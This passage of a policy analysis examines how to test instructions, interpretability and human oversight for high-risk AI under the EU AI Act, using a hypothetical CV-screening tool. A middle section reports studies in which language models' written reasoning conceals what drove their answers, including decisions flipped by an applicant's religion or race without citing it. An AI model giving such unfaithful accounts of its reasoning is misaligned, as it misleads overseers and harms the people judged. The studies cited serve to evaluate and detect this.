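Medicine leaflets are one kind of instructions that EU law already requires companies to check with readers. Under Article 59(3) of Directive 2001/83/EC, a company must consult the kinds of patients who will take the medicine and use what it learns to make the leaflet readable and easy to follow. Under Article 61(1), it must also give the results to the authority that approves the medicine. These rules apply to all marketing authorisations granted after 30 October 2005.

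The directive doesn't prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one as an illustration, and companies may use another if they can justify it. In the Commission's example, the test goes as follows:

1. The company decides which information matters most, such as serious side effects and how to take the medicine.
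2. It writes questions about this information, usually 12 to 15, along with the correct answers.
3. It tries the questions on three to six people.
4. An interviewer gives each participant a full-colour copy of the leaflet and asks the questions aloud, for no more than 45 minutes.
5. The company revises the leaflet and tests new people until a group of ten does well enough. It then tests ten more.

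Participants might be asked what to do after missing a dose. For each question, they have to find the right passage in the leaflet, explain it in their own words and say what they would do. Sherwood's *User test*, a presentation by an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, summarises these tasks as "find, understand, act". The questions are worded differently from the leaflet and don't follow its order, so people can't answer by matching phrases.

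The example calls for at least 20 participants who resemble the patients. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists may not take part. The Commission advises companies to include people who find written information difficult, because a leaflet that these readers can use will also work for everyone else.

A pass requires 90% of participants to find the information and 90% of those to show that they understand it. For 20 participants this gives 16.2, which the Commission rounds down to 16. The company must reach 16 on every question and may not average the results, but the 16 people can differ from question to question.

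Requiring 16 out of 20 people to answer a single question about a patient leaflet correctly is a fairly low bar. With that result, the company can be 95% confident only that at least 60% of all patients would answer correctly. The test is much harder when the leaflet has to pass on every question. If 90% of patients could answer each of 15 questions, and their answers were independent, the leaflet would still fail about half the time.

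The company must also submit the questions, the answers, the interviewer's notes and the versions of the leaflet it tested. The authority can then check whether the questions were too easy, which the Commission expressly forbids.

This system has had problems. *Lesbarkeitsprüfungen von Packungsbeilagen* (2008), a German review of test reports, found weaknesses in how questions were chosen, answers judged and scores calculated. Rusko (2012) argued that none of the existing tests properly covered finding, reading, understanding and applying the information. A later Commission report, summarised by the European Parliament, found that the language in leaflets was often still too complex and recommended revising the guideline. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from Croatia's medicines agency HALMED, still referred companies to the 2009 version.

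So a leaflet can pass the test and still be hard for many patients to understand. But *Making leaflets clearer* points out that the test is stronger evidence than a readability formula. A formula that counts syllables and sentence lengths would rate "A score of 71 is good" as very easy to read, although a recruiter would learn almost nothing from it.

### Standards for testing instructions

General standards for instructions also include tests with readers. IEC/IEEE's *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), known as IEC/IEEE 82079-1, covers software as well as products from tins of paint to industrial plants. It lists completeness, correctness, conciseness and comprehensibility among the qualities of good information, and these closely match the wording of Article 13.

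The standard describes empirical methods of evaluation in its normative part, which contains the requirements. An annex of guidance separates three checks:

| Check in the annex | What it could involve for the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness check | The assessor ticks off the required items |
| Desk check of effectiveness | An expert reads the instructions and looks for likely misunderstandings |
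| Empirical check of effectiveness | Recruiters use the instructions to answer questions or carry out tasks |

A desk check is cheaper and can catch many problems, such as two names for the same button. But the expert has to guess what a recruiter would misunderstand, and someone who already knows the tool is likely to guess badly.

The AI Act does not require providers to follow this standard. IEC/IEEE intend it mainly for committees that write other standards, and its contents apply only where another publication refers to them. prEN 18229-2 could therefore include the empirical methods by reference, as long as it states clearly whether the provider must use them.

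For software, ISO/IEC/IEEE 26513 covers how to plan and run usability tests of user documentation. According to tcworld's *ISO/IEC/IEEE standard 26513 calls for early testing of user documentation*, the standard strongly emphasises testing with real users during development. Early testing makes sense for the CV-screening tool because, when recruiters misunderstand a passage, the cause may be a badly designed screen, which is still easy to change at that stage.

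### Three test questions for recruiters

Suppose the instructions for the CV-screening tool explain three things. The score is the share of the vacancy's weighted requirements that the tool found in the application. The tool often misreads scanned documents. Stopping a run holds back all letters, and any application without a score still needs a person to read it. A test could then include these questions:

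| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Your manager sees a score of 71 and asks whether the applicant has a 71% chance of doing well in the job. What do you say? | No. The tool found 71% of the weighted requirements in the application. It doesn't predict how well someone will do the job. |
| An experienced nurse has sent a photograph of her certificate and is near the bottom of the list. What might have happened, and what do you do? | The tool may have misread the certificate. I open the original and, if it is valid, override the ranking. |
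| Halfway through a run, you notice that the vacancy lists the wrong qualification. What do you do, and what happens to the applicants without a score? | I stop the run and correct the vacancy. Nobody has rejected these applicants, and a person still has to read their applications. |

The second question uses "photograph" where the instructions use "scanned", so recruiters have to understand the passage to apply it. A full test would need more questions, for instance about the logs.

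The pass rule could be:

- The provider tests 20 recruiters who have never used the tool and who work for the kinds of employer it sells to.
- They have the instructions in front of them but get no other help.
- An answer counts only if the recruiter finds the passage, explains it correctly and describes the right action.
- At least 18 of the 20 must succeed on each question.
- If fewer succeed on any question, the provider rewrites the instructions and repeats the whole test with 20 new recruiters.

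The threshold of 18 is stricter than the one for medicines because recruiters read documents for a living, and applicants suffer if recruiters misunderstand the instructions. Even so, 18 out of 20 shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 72% of such recruiters would succeed.

Each question needs to be counted separately. If all 20 recruiters answer the first and third questions correctly but only 14 answer the second correctly, 54 of the 60 answers are correct. That average of 90% looks like a pass, but 6 of the 20 recruiters would not know what to do about the nurse's certificate.

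The provider should also have to report every test attempt. If 80% of recruiters understand a passage, it has about a 21% chance of reaching the 18 out of 20 needed to pass. A provider that tested the unchanged passage five times would have about a 68% chance of passing at least once. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* explains that consultation on a medicine leaflet only shows which sections need work and does not itself improve the text.

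### Reading and remembering the instructions at work

Participants in such a test have the instructions in front of them and know that they contain the answer. The interviewer's question also draws their attention to the problem. At the hospital, nobody asks the recruiter about the photographed certificate. The nurse appears near the bottom of the list, and the recruiter has no reason to consult the instructions without first suspecting a mistake.

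Many recruiters may never open the instructions, and the test would give the same result even if nobody at the hospital read them. If 90% of recruiters could find the right answer but only 40% (an invented figure) ever look, at most 36% will have learned it from the instructions.

A provider could test whether recruiters remember the instructions by taking them away and repeating the questions a month later. This would be useful for tasks a recruiter has to do quickly, such as stopping a run. It still wouldn't show what happens at work, because everyone in the test has read the instructions at least once.

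It might be better to rely less on memory. The tool could show a short warning next to every scanned document, with a link to the original. IEC/IEEE 82079-1 also applies to information on a screen, so the provider could test the warning's wording as it would test a printed page. To find out whether recruiters still act on the warning after seeing it a hundred times, the provider would need an experiment that plants errors in their normal work.

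### Differences between deployers

Medicine leaflets have a fairly clear readership, but professional deployers vary widely. A hospital group with 50 recruiters might buy the same CV-screening tool as a small nursing home whose manager hires twice a year. It would be hard to find 20 people who represent both, and questions written for them would be useless for border guards or radiologists. A provider could reasonably argue that no single test suits all these readers.

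This is a good reason not to put a fixed set of questions into the standard, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. According to VDE, the provider must adapt the instructions to the competence and needs of the people who deploy the system. To do that, it has to decide who those people are, and it can then recruit some of them for the test. If the provider says that the tool is suitable for managers who rarely hire, some of the 20 participants should be such managers. If those managers fail the test, the provider can improve the instructions or restrict the tool to trained recruiters.

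The law on medicine leaflets already requires consultation with the target group. The company writes the questions for its own product, and the authority judges whether they are good enough. A standard on transparency could likewise require a test with intended users and a pass mark set in advance, but let the provider write the questions.

Testing instructions on professionals would also have a precedent. In *User/readability testing* (2017), the Hungarian medicines regulator, OGYÉI, encourages companies to test additional materials on a medicine's risks with patients, health professionals or both. The Commission's method for testing leaflets, however, excludes health professionals because they know too much about medicines to stand in for patients.

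The time needed depends mainly on the number of reader groups. Twenty interviews of 45 minutes take 15 hours. If the hospital's IT staff and managers also need the instructions, the provider might have to test three groups, which takes 45 hours plus the time to find participants. Most companies can manage this, but it is harder if they have to repeat the interviews after every software update.

The rules for medicines offer some ways to save money on testing. Companies generally need a new consultation only after significant changes to a leaflet, and they can sometimes rely on tests of similar leaflets. Testing in one European language is normally enough if the company then checks the translations carefully. For the CV-screening tool, a new way of calculating the score would justify another 20 interviews, but a new button colour would not.

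## Checking whether outputs can be interpreted

A recruiter who understands the instructions knows what a score of 71 means but may not know why a particular nurse got it. Whether the provider must give reasons for individual scores depends on how one reads "interpret" in Article 13.

### Three readings of "interpret"

The European Commission's *Article 13* treats interpreting a system's output separately from explaining it. The general duty in the first paragraph concerns interpreting. Explaining comes up only in the list of what the instructions must contain, which requires the provider to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A provider whose system lacks that ability would arguably have nothing to describe.

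Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, distinguishes a broad sense of interpretability, which is understanding how a system generally works, from a narrow one, which is understanding why it produced a certain output. There is also a more basic reading, which is knowing what the output means. Each calls for a different test:

| What the recruiter has to understand | Example | What to test |
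|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the output | A score of 71 is not a probability | Answers to questions about the instructions |
| How the tool generally works | It tends to misread scanned documents | Predictions of how the tool will treat new applications |
| The reasons for one output | This nurse lost points because of her certificate | Whether the stated reasons are true, and whether they help |

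Schnurr thinks that general information about the system will usually be enough, and that only severe risks in particular fields might require reasons for individual outputs. This reading is convenient for providers, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the think-tank project behind the paper. But Panigutti and colleagues, whom Schnurr cites, read the Commission's original proposal in much the same way.

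The reading is least convincing when a recruiter has to decide about one applicant. Knowing that 5% of scores are wrong doesn't help her tell whether this nurse's score is wrong. Article 14 requires that overseers can correctly interpret the output, which arguably includes recognising that a low score came from an unreadable certificate. The provider could meet that need fairly simply by listing which of the vacancy's requirements the tool found in the application. If the tool shows reasons for its scores, though, someone should check whether those reasons are true.

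### Faithfulness

Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough that people can read the reasons for an output directly from them. According to Schnurr, these models are usually less accurate than complex ones, especially with text. Providers of complex models often add a second program to explain each output afterwards. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to the output.

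Such an estimate can be plausible and wrong. An explanation is called faithful if it names what really drove the output, and one can test this by changing the inputs:

1. Save the tool's scores and explanations for a few hundred real applications.
2. In each application, change something that the explanation calls important and leave the rest alone.
3. Separately, change something that the explanation calls unimportant.
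4. Run the tool again and compare the new scores with what the explanation would lead one to expect.

Suppose the nurse's original score is 71 (all the numbers are invented):

| Part of the application | Effect according to the explanation | Score after the tester changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care experience | Added 18 points | 70 |
| Nursing certificate | Added 12 points | 58 |
| Layout in a single column | None | 60 |

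The explanation is roughly right about the certificate but wrong about intensive care experience, which hardly affects the tool's score. It also omits the layout, which is worth 11 points. Because one application could be atypical, the provider would need a limit for the whole set, such as a minimum share of changes that the explanation predicts to within 5 points.

Some explanations refer to a part inside the model, such as one that supposedly recognises qualifications. The tester can switch that part off, or replace its values with those from another application, and see whether the score changes as expected. This requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital rarely has.

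Both versions of the test can mislead. If the application mentions intensive care in three places, removing one mention may not change the score. Deleting a passage may also make the application unlike any the tool has processed, and the gap itself could lower the score. Replacing a passage with another realistic one is therefore usually safer than deleting it.

An expert's judgment that the explanations look sensible is not enough. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and the same kind of classifier on random labels. In their example, it was hard to tell from the SHAP explanations which classifier had learned anything about cancer.

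### The written reasoning of language models

A recruitment tool built on a language model can give reasons for its outputs in plain sentences. Many of these models write step-by-step reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a provider might be tempted to show this to recruiters as an explanation.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

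Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions, totalling 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A recruiter who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most acknowledgements.

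These percentages depend heavily on who does the scoring. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways:

| Scoring method | Reasoning rated faithful |
|---|---|
| A search for 38 text patterns | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a panel of three language models for cases without a match | 82.6% |
| A separate language model that asks whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

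With a pass mark of 80%, the models as a group would pass under the second method and fail under the other two. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the second method and seventh under the third. A standard that set a pass mark for faithfulness would therefore also have to specify the scoring method, including the instructions for any AI judge.

Exam questions with hints are quite different from recruitment decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They had another model suggest factors that might influence a decision and write two versions of each application that differed in one factor. They then counted how often the decision flipped in each direction and how often the models cited that factor in their reasoning.

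In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision after the researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion. The finances were identical, but its reasoning described the same level of debt as a serious problem in one version and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

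The hiring test used 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Several models favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points while rarely citing gender or race. One also favoured Spanish speakers. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. But the method doesn't require access to a model's internals, and a provider could use it on any recruitment tool.

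*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a way to test the reasons a model gives. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant and gives the lack of night-shift experience as the decisive reason, the tester adds that experience to the application and runs the tool again. If the tool still rejects the applicant, the stated reason was not decisive.

A harder problem is finding out which parts of a long chain of thought mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took language models' solutions to maths problems and had the model finish each one 50 times from every step. They counted a step as important if it sharply changed how often the model reached its original answer. In one solution, a sentence in which the model checked its own work had no effect on that rate, but a very similar sentence later on raised it from about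 52% to 94%.

AI judges that read only the text were poor at finding the important steps. Models trained specifically for this task did fairly well on wrong solutions, but on correct solutions only 8% to 29% of the steps they ranked highest had mattered. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect ranking would have scored about 56% to 72%.

Du and colleagues also asked a small model for moral judgements on 100 stories. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one reasoning step that mattered to the verdict. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step.

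The study used small models and did not test human readers, though a recruiter would probably not do much better than the AI judges. Du and colleagues also mention earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. These findings may not help much in recruitment, where a model can probably produce a plausible score without written reasoning.

### Stability and the choice of explanation

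A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the system. A stability test compares explanations with each other, for example:

- the same method, run twice on the same application
- two methods on the same application
- the same method on two applications that differ only in a phone number
- the same method before and after the provider retrains the tool, for an applicant whose score has stayed the same

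The tester could count how many of the three main reasons match in each pair. LIME can fail even the first comparison because, according to Schnurr, it may give contradictory explanations for the same input.

Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction of a person's income. SHAP gave a large role to the first of the 12 inputs, while another method gave the largest role to the ninth. They also trained two models on diabetes data that agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet the explanations could differ even when both models made the same prediction for a patient.

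A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as an income €10,000 higher. For a standard credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. A bank could choose one that mentions income and leave out one that mentions age.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure somewhat different things. Agreement is also only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since a program that gives "relevant experience" as the main reason for every score is perfectly stable even if that reason is wrong.

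Bordt and colleagues, writing while the AI Act was still a draft, concluded that nobody should rely on such explanations when the giver and the recipient have opposing interests. They argued that there is usually no single true reason for a complex model's output. The provider can choose among many plausible methods, settings and reference datasets, and an examiner has no basis for calling the choice incorrect. An examiner who can run the system would do better to ignore the explanations and test the system's decisions directly.

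This argument is strongest for a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination. It is weaker for the recruiter, because she and the provider both want the tool to find good nurses, and Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful when interests align. An assessor's position is closer to the applicant's, because the provider wants to pass the assessment. The assessor could require the provider to fix the explanation method and its settings before any testing, which would make it harder for the provider to pick a flattering explanation for each case. For evidence about discrimination, paired applications like those of Arcuschin and colleagues are a much better source than the tool's own explanations.

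### Usefulness

Even a faithful and stable explanation may not help the recruiter. An early study of this, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom in the New York version, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

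In the first experiment, the model's formula had either two or eight inputs. People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they were no more likely to follow its good predictions than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its formula. The model greatly overpriced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than those who didn't.

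The second and fourth experiments gave the same result, but the third did not. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference largely disappeared when the screen warned people that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment.

The participants were members of the public estimating prices with a simple formula, so the results may not carry over to recruiters. They do show that being able to predict a model and being able to notice its mistakes are different skills. A usefulness test therefore has to begin with a specific task:

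1. Decide what the explanation is for, such as spotting scores based on misread documents.
2. Randomly assign recruiters to work with or without explanations.
3. Give both groups the same applications, including some with wrong scores, as in the error-detection tests described earlier.
4. Compare the groups, using an improvement target set before the test.

A third group could receive explanations that belong to other applications. If these helped as much as the real ones, the content of the explanations would hardly matter.

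Suppose that 60 recruiters take part, half of them with explanations. Each judges 20 applications, four of which have wrong scores. Before seeing each score, the recruiters also guess whether it will be above 50. The results are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses about the score | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong scores rejected | 72 of 120 (60%) | 54 of 120 (45%) |
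| Correct scores rejected | 48 of 480 (10%) | 24 of 480 (5%) |

The explanations made the tool more predictable and halved the number of needless overrides, but the recruiters also missed more of the wrong scores. Their ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones (sensitivity, d′) was about 1.5 in both groups, so they had only become more willing to accept the tool's scores.

The explanations pass if their purpose was to help recruiters anticipate what the tool would do, but fail if it was to help them spot misread documents. The drop from 60% to 45% is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.5 to 27.5 percentage points if all the judgements were independent, and is probably wider because each recruiter judged four wrong scores.

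### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and the case for a design principle

Providers can find methods in ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability published in September 2025 (ISO, 2025). It describes how different approaches can serve the objectives of different groups, including end users. According to its scope statement, it gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives throughout a system's life cycle.

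An assessor could use the specification to ask better questions. If a provider chose SHAP, for example, the assessor could ask who the explanations are for, what they should achieve and why SHAP suits that purpose. But the specification is guidance rather than a harmonised standard, and its scope mentions no pass marks or compulsory tests.

One could argue that standards can't go much further, and that interpretability can only be a design principle. Schnurr provides much of the case for this view, writing that interpretability is hard to measure objectively, that a threshold is therefore equally hard to define, and that both depend on the audience.

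Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability a "latent property", which nobody can measure directly, and propose measuring its effects on what people do. Similarly, a language teacher can't measure knowledge of French directly, but can check whether a pupil understands a letter. This approach suits Article 13 well, because the article requires that deployers can use the output appropriately, and an assessor can observe how they use it.

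Relying on usefulness tests raises two serious objections. The first is that the provider may choose an easy task. In the example above, it could report the rise in correct guesses and leave out the missed errors. A standard could make this harder by requiring the task to come from the provider's own risk assessment. If misread certificates are a listed risk that the explanation is supposed to reduce, the test would have to include them.

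The second objection is that a false explanation can pass a test that measures only the average result. Suppose the tool is again wrong in 5% of cases and every needless override leads to a wrong decision. Recruiters without explanations would then make the wrong decision in 11.5% of cases. Explanations that persuaded them to accept every output would reduce this to 5%, even if every reason given were made up. The provider therefore has to report separately the tool's errors that recruiters miss, and test whether the explanations are faithful.

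With these safeguards, the draft standard's clause on interpretation support could require a usefulness test without prescribing a method of explanation. Providers could then compare explanations with simpler aids. Schnurr suggests that telling people how uncertain the system is about an output may sometimes work better than explaining the output. For the nurse with the badly scanned certificate, a note saying "low confidence: check the original document" might help the recruiter more than a list of reasons for the score.

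## How providers and notified bodies carry out the assessment

Who carries out the conformity assessment and what they have to examine largely determine whether anyone tests the CV-screening tool with recruiters before it goes on sale. For most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. Some biometric systems and regulated products need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this task.

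### The routes in Article 43

The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rewrote Article 43(3), which covers regulated products. It did not change the conformity assessment routes for Annex III systems.

| System | Who assesses it | Do harmonised standards change the route? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, border control and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider (internal control) | No |
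| Biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the standards | Yes |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body | Sometimes |
| Products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars and now machinery | Whoever the product law requires | Article 43 does not apply |

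A system that falls under both Section A and Annex III follows the procedure in the product law. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays them.

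Recruitment systems could later move to a stricter route, because Article 43(6) lets the Commission use a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) to extend notified body assessment to the systems listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III.

### When standards remove the need for a notified body

A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include Articles 13 and 14. The only standard cited so far, EN 18286, supports Article 17, which is in Section 3, so applying it does not qualify a provider for internal control. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

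Some product laws contain a similar option. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of toys, which a manufacturer can assess itself if it applies harmonised standards. If the toy is also a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of Section 2. If these leave out even one requirement, such as human oversight, the manufacturer cannot assess the toy itself.

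This makes the wording of the oversight standard especially important for biometrics. If its clause on automation bias required only a training text, a provider that supplied the text and met the other standards would get the presumption of conformity. It could also avoid the notified body that might have asked for a test.

### Internal control under Annex VI

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the three checks that make up internal control. The provider must:

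1. verify that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with Article 17
2. examine the information in the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements of Section 2
3. verify that the design and development process, and the monitoring planned for after the sale, are consistent with that documentation

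A compliance manager at the company that makes the CV-screening tool could do most of this at a desk, and she doesn't have to watch a recruiter use the tool. She would check that the company has a testing procedure, read the oversight material in the file, and ask the developers whether they did what the file describes.

If the developers tested the tool with recruiters, the results are in the file and she has to take them into account. If they didn't, nothing in Annex VI requires her to arrange a test. She might still conclude that the file has too little evidence to show compliance with Article 14, particularly if she reads the testing duty in Article 9 as covering overseers. That would be her own judgement, though, and she works for the company that wants to sell the tool.

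The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the provider takes sole responsibility for it, and keeps the declaration for ten years. The provider also registers the system in an EU database and attaches the CE marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the marking. The CV-screening tool will have no such number, so the hospital can tell that nobody outside the company had to approve it.

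Internal control is quick and relatively cheap, the provider knows its product better than any outsider, and an authority can investigate later. However, Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires only one assessment of the quality management system and has no equivalent of the repeated audits that notified bodies carry out. A substantial modification of the AI system triggers a new assessment, but a gradual change in how recruiters use the tool does not.

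### What the technical documentation must contain about oversight

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, and several entries concern oversight:

- a basic description of the user interface and the instructions for use
- an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output
- detailed information on how people monitor and control the system
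- the testing procedures and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements of Section 2
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed

The first three entries mainly require descriptions. The provider of the CV-screening tool could write that recruiters can override every score, that a warning about automation bias appears at login, and that a panel shows which requirements the tool found in each application. All of this could be true even if recruiters accept nearly every wrong score.

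The entries on testing are more useful to a demanding assessor. Human oversight is one of the requirements in Section 2, so she can ask which metric the provider used for it. A provider that used none would have to argue that no metric is relevant to Article 14. That is hard to defend for the stop function, because an engineer can time how long the system takes to stop. For the recruiter's vigilance, the provider might argue that no accepted metric exists, which is difficult to disprove without a standard.

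Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may present these elements on a simplified form that the Commission will provide and notified bodies must accept. The design of the form's box on human oversight could matter a good deal. Providers will mostly just describe their measures if that is all the box requires, but requiring test results as well would prompt small providers to run a test.

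### A self-assessment with AESIA's guide

Until the standards are ready, providers that assess their own systems can work from AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025). The guide came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with companies. It goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and illustrates the measures with an insulin pump and a system for granting social aid. AESIA dated this version December 2025 and planned to update it after the Omnibus.

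Following the guide for the CV-screening tool would produce roughly the evidence in the third column. The last column shows what a stricter assessor could ask for.

| Point of Article 14(4) | Main measure in the guide | Evidence in the file | A stricter assessor could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Information on capabilities and limitations | Manuals | Recruiters' answers to questions about the tool's weaknesses |
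| (b) Automation bias | A "forced error" mode and training | A manual for the mode, a training plan | The share of planted errors that recruiters caught |
| (c) Interpret the output | Adapted language, counterfactual explanations | Manuals | A comparison of recruiters with and without the explanations |
| (d) Disregard or override | A person who can validate or change the tool's proposals | A description of the tool's level of autonomy | Overrides of right and wrong scores in a pilot |
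| (e) Stop | A way to deactivate the tool immediately | A description of the mechanism | Stopping times under heavy load |

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that can help with the technical documentation. The provider draws up 20 of them, the deployer 11, and both contribute to one. They are manuals, statements of requirements and descriptions of governance. None is a report on how overseers performed, so a company could produce all 32 without having a recruiter try the tool.

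AESIA wants someone to test overseers, but it restricts the forced error mode to test environments because a planted error in real use could cause harm. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer runs it before the system goes live and during staff training. The hospital would therefore get the first results after the provider had signed its declaration, and the provider's file would contain only the manual.

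A stricter self-assessor could test the mode with recruiters from a few prospective customers before the sale and put the results in the file. Article 60 of the Act allows a provider to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before placing it on the market, alone or with prospective deployers, subject to safeguards. The Omnibus extended this option to products under Section A of Annex I.

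AESIA also recommends that the system record what it proposed and what the person decided. If a pilot at the hospital covered 1,000 scores and recruiters changed 3 of them, the assessor would have a reason to look more closely, because the tool may have been nearly always right or recruiters may have approved whatever it proposed. Someone independent would need to re-read a sample of the applications to find out which. The log costs almost nothing to keep, so an assessor could reasonably ask for it even from a small company.

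### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

The provider applies to a notified body of its choice, which assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the AI system. The European Commission's *Annex 7* sets out its powers to obtain data, evidence and tests, and these powers are much stronger than any in Annex VI.

| Step | What the notified body does | Must anyone watch a person oversee the system? |
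|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (point 3) | Examines the provider's procedures and decides whether they comply with Article 17 | No |
| Documentation and data (4.3) | Examines the file, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant | No |
| Further evidence and tests (4.4) | May demand more from the provider, and must run adequate tests itself, as appropriate, if the provider's tests do not satisfy it | Only if the notified body considers it necessary |
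| Access to the model (4.5) | May examine the trained model and its parameters as a last resort | No |
| Decision (4.6) | Issues a certificate, or refuses with detailed reasons | No |
| Surveillance (point 5) | Carries out periodic audits and may test the system again | Only if the notified body considers it necessary |

Point 4.4 matters most for oversight. Suppose a company sells a face recognition system that helps football stadiums spot banned fans. The company's file shows that the software never releases a match until two people have confirmed it. That covers the rule on double confirmation, but the file contains no evidence of how well those people compare faces.

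The notified body could also require a test of the double check by stadium employees. To use invented figures, the provider might give pairs of employees 200 matches to check, 20 of them false. If both members of a pair confirm the same 6 of the 20 false matches, the double check lets through 30% of them. Such a test would take an afternoon, and the notified body would learn how often pairs confirm false matches, which it could not learn by inspecting the software.

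The notified body would then have to decide whether 30% is too many. Article 14 contains no threshold, so the notified body would probably compare the result with the provider's own criteria for acceptable risk. If those criteria don't cover reviewers' mistakes, it could ask the provider for criteria that do. A notified body may hesitate to rely on a threshold of its own, because it must give detailed reasons for a refusal and the provider can appeal. It also has a commercial reason to hesitate, because the provider chose it and pays its fees.

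The notified body may access the trained model only after a reasoned request, when all other reasonable means of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. Some tests of explanations require this access, but human oversight can be tested without it, using only a working copy of the system and some people to use it.

The certificate is valid for at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product under Annex I. During that time, the notified body audits the quality management system and can enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems. Annex VII does not give the notified body a similar right to visit the stadium, where the overseers work. It may learn about the overseers through the provider's post-market monitoring if the stadium reports its problems.

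### *Schmitt* and the duty to inspect

A notified body's powers can differ considerably from its duties. The Court of Justice dealt with this difference in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), a case about breast implants that it decided on 16 February 2017.

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received the implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

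The Court held that the medical devices directive then in force placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Whether patients could claim damages depended largely on national law, and the German courts eventually rejected Schmitt's claim.

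The Court was interpreting a different law, so *Schmitt* is only a guide to how it might read the AI Act. Annex VII also expressly refers to additional tests. Still, if the Court took the same approach, a notified body would have no general duty to watch stadium employees at work. Complaints from wrongly ejected fans would change this, because they would be evidence that the oversight measures might not be effective.

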